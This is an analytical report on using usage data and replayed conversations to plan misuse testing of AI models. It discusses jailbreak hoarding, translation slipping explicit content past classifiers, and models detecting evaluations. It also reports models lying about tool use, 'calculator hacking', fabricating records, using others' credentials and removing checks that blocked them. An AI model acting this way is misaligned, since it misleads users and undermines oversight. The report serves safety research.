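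In some clusters the classifiers flagged too much, including requests for help with résumés (apparently because of the personal information in them), harmless programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. In others they flagged too little. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused requests that the classifiers missed, so a missed flag does not mean that the user succeeded.

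A red team can build tests from findings like these. If translation gets explicit material past a classifier, the team can test whether it also works for more dangerous requests. However, the comparison can miss misuse because Anthropic treated Claude's ratings as correct. Those ratings matched human ratings well but imperfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.84 on 200 conversations. If a request is so well disguised that both Claude and the classifiers rate it harmless, the comparison shows no disagreement for the testers to investigate.

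### Agent studies in 2026 and the meaning of cluster sizes

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies with the tool. One of them, METR, studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026 to estimate how much time coding agents save. Its early results suggest that newer models save users more time.

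The pilot sample is a limited guide to testing agents. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), all the conversations came from people on individual plans, and the Claude Code users had also agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The sample included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, so a test plan based on it would rely on individual subscribers to represent companies that build agents into their own systems.

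Anthropic strongly advises against using cluster names to measure how common a harm is. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior, and Claude tends to describe minor problems in strong terms. For instance, it may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice." If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation without allowing "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in every one.

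Cluster sizes are uncertain too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to report alone, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. A tester who gave 3% of the budget to a cluster with 3% of the conversations would be treating a rough, partly random figure as exact.

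Anthropic recommends using fixed categories, with an option for "nothing notable," to estimate how common something is, and using clusters to see what each category contains. But the results still depend on how the questions are worded. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic withheld one entire set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected a badly phrased question had made them misleading.

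For an agent product, the most useful figures may be the shares of sessions that used each tool or had each permission. Ordinary code can count these sessions, so the figures don't depend on how Claude describes a conversation. They show how often customers use a configuration, but reveal little about what they use it for.

Outside red teams get less detail than the developer. Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse but redacted those that described how users got around its safeguards. Publishing them could have helped attackers, but they are also the clusters an outside tester would most want to see. Redactions and removals affected between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study.

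Privacy protection can also remove details about configurations. Anthropic gave the pilot's clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description contained phrases from the software. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, so that only extremely widely used tools could appear this way. An attacker's custom-built tool will therefore be even less likely to show up in the published data.

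### Customers whose conversations stay out of view

Some business customers buy access under zero data retention agreements, which require the developer to keep neither the prompt nor the response after processing a request. According to Anthropic's 2024 paper, even the safety version of Clio leaves out certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations with these agreements.

A larger sample of the remaining traffic can't correct for this. Suppose 40% of an agent's traffic comes from customers with zero retention, and network scanning makes up 5% of their use but 1% of everyone else's. The true share is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%, but the developer would measure about 1% from the visible conversations, however many it analyzed. Replay tests have the same gap because a developer can't replay conversations it never kept.

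The gap affects content more than volume. OpenAI still collects usage statistics and other metadata that contain no customer content. A developer in this position may know that a bank's agents made two million requests to a certain model but not what the agents were doing.

In 2026 both companies concluded that checking each interaction separately was no longer enough. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across several sessions and accounts, so detecting it requires storing data long enough to compare activity across them. Anthropic therefore introduced a 30-day retention rule with Claude Fable 5, but many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult to accept.

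In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but doesn't see the content. The customer can investigate and choose to share more. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's retention rule.

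Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a similar system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to the 30-day rule, including Claude Fable 5.2, and offers eligible customers temporary zero retention for the Fable models until the new system is ready. The main arrangements differ in what the developer's staff can learn:

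| Arrangement | Where the content stays | What the developer's staff can learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Category and severity of alerts |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | With OpenAI, encrypted | No human review of content unless the law requires it |
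| OpenAI Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | Flagged content |
| Anthropic Covered Models, default | With Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Automated review by default |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage and automated review | In the customer's cloud account | Flags go to the customer, with no Anthropic human review required |

Although these systems could stop more attacks than per-request checks, they give testers less information than readable conversations would. An alert might show that someone tried to misuse an agent for hacking, but it would not include the wording or sequence of steps that a red team would need to reproduce the attack and look for variations. Unless customers share those details, testers may know which safeguard attackers are targeting without knowing how they are trying to defeat it.

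The engineering is also unfinished. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali describes protections such as encryption and remote attestation, a way to prove to another party which software a computer is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems.

### The contractor conversations that nobody monitored

Monitoring can also miss traffic because of a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on August 14, 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

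A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. The platforms averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a usage-weighted plan that included them would have given them plenty of tests. But Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, had not considered the platforms as a place where misuse could happen. A configuration left out of the plan gets no tests, however heavily people use it.

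The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them later without sampling or thresholds. Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message people sent during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

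This is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided Claude flagged the right transcripts, but less so about the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with a company that employed its contractors. It retroactively raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low," and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. To find such gaps, a developer needs to list every route by which people can reach its models, including those for staff and contractors, and check which ones the safeguards and logs cover.

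Anthropic learned of a second incident on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this kind of access had been possible for several weeks.

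## How well replayed traffic predicts failures after release

A developer that keeps readable conversations can replay them to an unreleased model and see how it replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and its June 2026 study of the method is the best evidence so far for using usage data to guide testing. The median forecast of how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary chats was off by a factor of 1.5. Overall, though, the forecasts for the newest model were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The method also can't measure very rare failures, and it doesn't test resistance to attack.

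### Turning old conversations into tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives them a "prefix," and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
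3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for the AI graders that label each kind, and count. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

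Because the sample is uniform, tests are weighted purely by usage, and each kind of use gets tests in proportion to its share of messages. Long conversations count for more, as they do in some of Clio's samples.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

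The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing part of the study because the team committed to them before seeing the outcomes. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

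The formula for ordinary harm uses the usage share, the chance of failure and the loss. Replay estimates the product of the first two, so testers don't have to count harmful requests. But this combined rate can hide a weak safeguard when few users ask for harmful help. After release, GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies. Users may have asked for such help in 1,590 of every 100,000 messages and received it 1% of the time, or asked in 32 and received it about half the time. In the second case, the safeguard would be far weaker against someone determined to misuse the model.

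### How accurate the forecasts were

A median error of 1.5× means that if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because a few kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times as common as others, and any method that identifies the common ones will produce a high correlation.

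The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly perfect to badly wrong. These are some of the best and worst, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
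| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay did best at forecasting how often the model would lie about tools. This behavior became three times as common with the new model, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly.

The team compared replay with a set of deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI already uses for system cards and launch decisions. The set consists of real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. Where the actual rate changed by at least 1.5×, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

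Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism. The models gave no unsafe replies to those prompts in any release, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Without the three extremism cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Difficult prompts are also poor at showing how common a failure will be. To turn their results into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating each category's scores to the actual rates for three earlier models. For help with non-violent crimes, this method estimated a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, while replay estimated 12.0. The actual rate was 11.4. Replay was more accurate in six of the nine categories, and its average advantage was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). However, they do not treat this result as confirmation,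 because they had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI chose the difficult prompts to expose weaknesses, so they can still be good tests even though they don't predict how often failures will occur after release. But a team that relies only on these prompts risks the "debugger's nightmare" that Frankl and colleagues described.

### Assuming that nothing will change

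A developer could also forecast GPT-5.4's failures by copying GPT-5.2's actual rates. This takes almost no effort, and replay did not beat it overall. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 for the hypothesis that replay was better). A forecast scores worse the less likely it made the observed number of failures, so large misses on common behaviors count heavily. Compared with copying, replay did worst on fabricated facts. Its better forecast for lying about tools nearly made up for that, but it also did much worse on calculator hacking.

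The team points out that replay beat copying the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which rates will change. The split also determines much of the result, because copying the old rate is by definition off by at least 1.5× in every category in the first group. The comparison across all 20 categories is therefore fairer.

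Copying old rates can never predict an increase. Replay would have alerted OpenAI to lying about tools, but it would have given false reassurance about fabricated facts, because it predicted that their rate would fall by half and the rate actually rose by a fifth.

Replay's predictions for GPT-5.4 were furthest off, relative to the actual rate, for calculator hacking. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that model's release. This is the study's only evidence that audits catch new problems, because the team knows of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

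To find the source of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through the same model. Any difference from its real behavior then had to come from the replay setup, such as tools that worked differently. The team also compared GPT-5.4's replies to old and new conversations within the same setup, which isolated the effect of changes in what people asked. Most of the largest errors came from the setup. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×.

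This is encouraging for usage weighting, because it means consumers' conversations changed little enough between releases for the old ones to remain useful. Williams and colleagues caution that the result may not hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the models' instructions. They now think replaying only the most recent traffic might have worked better.

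### Why rare failures do not appear

If a failure occurs in any one conversation with probability *p*, a random sample of *n* conversations misses it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in the formula for repeated attacks. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations and a sample of one million:

(1 − 0.0000001)¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ *e*^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

The replay has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. If customers then held a billion conversations with the model, the failure would occur about 100 times.

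OpenAI's stated limit for its own experiments, one in 200,000 messages, follows from its sample sizes. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one such failure on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a developer needs a sample of about 3/*p* messages, where *p* is the fraction of messages in which the failure occurs. That is 600,000 messages for a failure that occurs once in 200,000, and 30 million for one that occurs once in 10 million.

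Estimating how often a failure occurs takes much more data than observing it once. With *k* observed failures, the estimated rate is typically off by about 1/√*k* of its value, so an estimate good to about 10% needs around 100 failures. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that means replaying about a billion of them.

Unknown kinds of failure have to be even more common to be detected. When the team audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, it assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times. A behavior is nearly certain to appear that often only if it occurs about 20 times on average, or once in 35,000 conversations. The audit found nothing new, which rules out a common new problem if the assumption about the audit's sensitivity is right. However, a serious failure affecting one conversation in a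 million could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future way to study rare failures. The developer divides conversations into groups, replays more of them from the groups where failures seem likely, and then corrects for having done so. The corrected rate is:

overall rate = Σ *Wⱼ* × *kⱼ*/*nⱼ*

Here *Wⱼ* is group *j*'s share of real traffic, *nⱼ* is the number of conversations replayed from it, and *kⱼ* is the number of failures among them.

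Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and 90% of cases come from conversations about network security, which make up 0.1% of traffic. The failure then occurs in nine of every 100,000 network security conversations. A developer that replays one million conversations, half of them about network security, can expect 45 failures in that half. A uniform sample of one million would contain 0.1 failures on average.

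The raw result, 45 failures in a million conversations, is 450 times the true rate. The correction gives 0.001 × 45/500,000, or 9 in 100 million, close to the true rate of 10 in 100 million. The difference comes from failures in the rest of the traffic, where the other 500,000 replays will almost certainly find none.

Finding zero failures in 500,000 replays there rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 6 in a million, which is 60 times the failure's true overall rate. Stratified sampling can therefore measure a rare failure well where the developer expects it, but still miss most of it if the developer has guessed wrong. It also requires a lot of stored traffic. The developer in this example would need about 500 million stored conversations to have 500,000 different security conversations to replay.

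Even so, the method lets a developer choose how many tests each group gets, which usage weighting needlessly ties to the group's share of traffic. A developer can run half its tests on 0.1% of its traffic and still calculate an unbiased overall rate, as long as it weights each group's results by traffic share. But the method can't find a failure that no past conversation would trigger, such as one that depends on a tool the old model didn't have.

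### Agents and simulated tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original session. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems is unsafe because it could leak data or damage something.

The team's solution was to have another AI model simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes the result that the command would probably have returned. The team gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a searchable database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. Because it has a copy of the code, the simulator can often run the command and return the real output.

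The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of a session's final turn and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also served as the tool simulator, so a stronger judge might still notice differences.

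The sessions came from about 120,000 uses of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, by its employees, and only from cases where OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the misbehavior rates were close to those in the original sessions. A customer's agent that works with a private database would be much harder to reproduce. OpenAI's staff are also an unlikely source of misuse, so the test is better evidence of whether agent replay is technically possible than of what it would find among customers.

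Realism matters because models can behave differently when they detect a test. When asked whether conversations were real or tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points in a test of whether agents respect warnings. Agents succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting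 malicious instructions, probably because they took the warning for a trick. Telling agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose, whether true or false, changed the results substantially.

The matches between tests and real situations were approximate, but the finding favors replay for estimating ordinary failure rates. Replay's advantage may not last. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned in December 2026 that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and that inconsistent results from simulated tools can reveal even a replayed conversation as artificial.

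### When old public chats replace recent traffic

Outside testers can't replay a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead tested the method on WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that people agreed to make public in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

For ordinary chat, replaying old conversations predicted failures after release fairly well. In the main study, predictions for three GPT-5-series models were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

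WildChat did much worse on six kinds of agent-related misbehavior, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses probably explain much of that figure, because they also report an average error of only 3.6× across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. However, WildChat did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate.

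Still, these chats seem likely to be a poor guide to agents. About two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in the comparison came from ChatGPT, which people use for far less agent work than Codex, so the errors for a programming agent could be even larger. A company launching its first agent product has a similar problem, because its chat logs, even if recent and plentiful, come from a different kind of use.

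### What the rates leave out

Except for the Codex experiment, the study covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Enterprise customers, API and Codex traffic, employees' chats, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. Many businesses build their agents through the API, so the main results are weak evidence about those agents. A user can also leave the sample by changing a privacy setting or opening a Temporary Chat.

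The 20 categories are an imperfect match for misuse. Several involve harmful requests, but none is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, and many concern a model misleading a user who has done nothing wrong. A developer could add categories, but failures in the most serious ones would probably be too rare for replayed traffic to predict well.

The same AI graders produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates, so if a grader misses a subtle kind of help with crime both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. Graders can also make more mistakes on one model than on another. OpenAI suggested this might explain some of GPT-5.5's worse results on production-like traffic and planned to investigate. The blogger thezvi replied in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to check its tests for flaws has to assume the worst until it has checked.

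Attackers are the largest omission in replayed traffic. Replay keeps the user's words fixed and stops after one reply, so the replayed user can't try another approach after a refusal. The team found no meaningful improvement when it simulated more than one turn. That is plausible for ordinary users but tells us little about people trying to get past a safeguard. Attackers may also have kept their best methods out of the old conversations.

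One result does suggest a link between how models behave in ordinary chats and in harder tests. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved in WildChat conversations, and compared the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Replacing Petri with ordinary chats could save developers a lot of expensive testing, but Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as poor judgment about when to refuse. A ranking also doesn't show how much effort it would take to break even the best model's safeguards.

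OpenAI continues to use other methods alongside replay. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation separately from fixed tests and from adversarial auditing, in which AI agents use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, those audits found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records without telling the user.

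## Why new attacks are missing from the traffic

Usage clusters, session counts and replayed conversations all come from what people have already done with a product. The main objection to planning misuse tests around them concerns attacks that someone has prepared but not yet used. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack loses value once the developer sees it, because the developer can then fix the weakness.
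2. Attackers know this, so they avoid using a valuable attack until the gain is worth the risk of losing it.
3. The most valuable attacks are therefore the least likely to appear in usage telemetry before someone uses them to do serious harm.

No attack can appear in telemetry before its first use. But ordinary failures tend to turn up in minor cases before they cause a major one, so a tester who watches the traffic has time to react. If the argument is right, attackers don't use their best methods for minor attacks, so the tester gets no such warning.

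### Rarity and concealment

Concealed attacks are easy to mistake for rare ones, because a developer sees few or none of either. A simple formula separates the two:

observed attacks = attempts × detection chance

An observed attack is one that the developer recognizes as an attack. In this invented example, people attack a product 100 times in a month:

| Kind of attack | Attempts | Detection chance | Expected observed attacks |
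|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| Concealed | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

Concealed attacks make up 10% of the attempts but only about 0.2% of the attacks the developer observes. If the developer divided 1,000 hours of testing in proportion to observed attacks, concealed attacks would get about two hours instead of 100.

With 100 times as much data, the developer could expect to observe 4,500 familiar attacks and 10 concealed ones. Ten examples would be useful to a red team, but concealed attacks would still be 0.2% of those observed. A larger sample makes the estimate more accurate when a failure is merely rare, as in the one-in-10-million case discussed under replay. It doesn't correct the undercount when attackers conceal what they do, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

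A developer that knew the chance of detecting an attack could estimate how many were attempted. Ten observed attacks at a 1% detection chance imply about 1,000 attempts, but at 0.1% they imply about 10,000. Staff can estimate the detection chance by attacking the product themselves and counting how often the monitors notice, although they can only try attacks they know about. Published research doesn't yet solve this. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), researchers have studied each type of attack separately, so their results are scattered and hard to compare.

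The correction also fails when the developer has observed no attacks, because zero divided by any detection probability is still zero. Better monitoring can help find unrecognized attacks in the traffic, but not attacks that the attacker is still holding back or preparing elsewhere.

### Whether exposure costs an attacker anything

The first premise depends on what developers do when they learn of a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They add that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, so an attacker could lose many jailbreaks by exposing one. Google is less optimistic and has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

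Companies don't always act on what they learn. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A May 2026 New York Times article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, described a loophole that let users get Claude to attack a computer network. The security firm LayerX had reported it to Anthropic weeks earlier, but it was still open. Closing it might also have stopped people from testing their own networks, and the article says companies sometimes leave loopholes open for reasons like this.

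An attacker also loses little when a jailbreak is blocked if well-known methods still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. An attacker who lost one jailbreak on either of those models could switch to another.

The premise is therefore most convincing for developers with strong safeguards and quick fixes, and for the harms they guard most closely. As a developer gets better at fixing jailbreaks, attackers have more reason to hide effective ones, and the developer's records become a worse guide to the attacks that exist.

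### When it pays to wait

The New York Times article says, without giving a source, that some people who discover a jailbreak hoard it so that companies won't close the loophole before they can use it. Direct evidence would be hard to find, since an unused jailbreak leaves no record with the developer, but two simple models show when hoarding would make sense.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, imagines an attacker who can use a jailbreak now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works halves every *h* months. If it does work, its value grows by a fixed amount each time AI capabilities double, which takes τ months. Compared with using it today, the expected value of waiting Δ months is:

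*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, *h*/ln 2 − τ, or about 1.44*h* − τ. If this is negative, the attacker should act at once.

The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of AI agents. With that value, waiting can raise the expected value of any jailbreak with a half-life of more than about three months. If the half-life is a year, the best delay is about 13 months. The jailbreak then has a 47% chance of still working but is worth four times as much if it does, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value.

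The essay doesn't specify the half-life of a jailbreak, and it may be short. AISI found a 40-fold difference in jailbreaking effort between two models, which suggests that some jailbreaks will stop working at the next release. But the essay notes that new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common ones. The essay's model also covers only one use of a jailbreak. An attacker who could use a jailbreak today and probably again next month would give up less by starting now.

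Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, allow for repeated use. Their model describes a means of attack by two probabilities. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker doesn't use it now. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker does. The stakes vary from one period to the next, and the attacker acts only when they reach a chosen threshold. The value of the attack is then:

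*V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

Here *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, *G* is the average gain when they do, and *w* discounts later gains (by 10% a year in the paper's examples).

In one example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, and using the attack halves its chance of surviving. If persistence, the chance that an unused attack will still work the next year, is only 10%, the attacker should act whatever the roll. If it is 100%, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher. Greater stealth favors acting sooner, because there is less reason to save a method that will probably survive being used.

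Waiting is most attractive when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. If the six faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with a persistence of 95% and a stealth of 10%, the attacker's best policy under the formula is to wait for a 16 or 32, which means doing nothing in four years out of six. When the stakes never change, the best policy is to use the attack as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev's example is criminals who make money from stolen credit card data.

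The second premise therefore fits ordinary fraud poorly but fits a government preparing for a conflict much better, and perhaps also a group waiting for a model that can do what it needs. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their own vulnerability by what they see while the stakes are low or moderate.

Even governments sometimes use an advantage too early. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute with Japan over a detained ship's captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other supplies, and China could not use the threat in the same way again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved it for a more important occasion.

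Neither model shows that anyone is hoarding jailbreaks. The essay calls it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are. A developer can't tell from its usage data, which would look the same whether attackers were saving good jailbreaks or had none.

### Attackers who are not on the platform

Attackers can do much of their preparation where the developer keeps no records. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, discussed this in an interview with the journalist Tabuchi (田渕, 2026), in *AIは何度も話しかけると“落ちる”*. When people run a downloadable model on their own computers, no prompts go to a provider, and investigators must rely on limited evidence such as network traffic. When Tabuchi asked whether state-backed groups avoid AI because it leaves logs, Chang replied that some use it heavily and others only to a limited extent.

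Attacks developed in private can work against commercial products. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports that attacks written with a small downloadable model succeeded against GPT-5 on 53% of harmful goals, compared with 13% for the next best automated method. OpenAI would have had a record of attempts to use such attacks, but not of anyone writing them.

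Some attackers may never need the commercial product. The New York Times article reports that stripping the guardrails from a downloadable model was very complicated a year earlier but now takes very little effort. Hiding from a developer like OpenAI or Anthropic matters mainly to attackers who want something that downloadable models can't yet do.

The July 2026 essay argues that many other people with the skills to build strong jailbreaks, such as experts in breaking into computer systems, aren't trying yet because models are still too weak for their purposes. They have nothing to conceal, but testers still can't find their methods in the traffic. When a more capable model makes the effort worthwhile, they will use methods that don't resemble those in the old traffic.

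### Curious users and serious attackers

Usage data does contain many attempts to get around safeguards, most of them probably by people who mean no harm. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in the summer of 2024 and surveyed 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. Just over a quarter of these regular users, 231 people, said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused.

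Their motives were entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information. The three were about equally common, and many people had more than one. About half of the 231 wanted specific information, but that doesn't mean they planned to misuse it. One person had run into trouble with a gory scene in a book, and another felt that the chatbot had misread an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these cases better than "jailbreaking."

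At that rate, a product with 10 million regular users would have about 2.5 million who had tried to get past a refusal. If 250 of them were planning serious harm, they would be one in 10,000 of that group. A test plan based on the visible attempts would almost entirely reflect what the rest were doing. It could still reduce ordinary failures, but the number of attempts would be a very poor measure of the danger from the 250.

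The survey relied on self-reports and covered chatbots rather than agents. It asked whether people had tried but not how skillfully, so it can't show how many attempts a red team would find worth studying.

### How long software flaws stay secret

Nobody can count the jailbreaks that attackers are keeping in reserve, but researchers have measured a similar problem in software, where zero-day attacks exploit flaws before the public knows about them. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for such attacks in the security company Symantec's records of programs downloaded on 11 million computers, including malicious ones that nobody had recognized at the time. Once Symantec could identify a malicious file, the researchers searched the old records to see when it had first appeared.

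They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known as zero-days. The attacks had lasted from 19 days to 30 months, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days. Some of these durations may be underestimates, because the records did not go back far enough.

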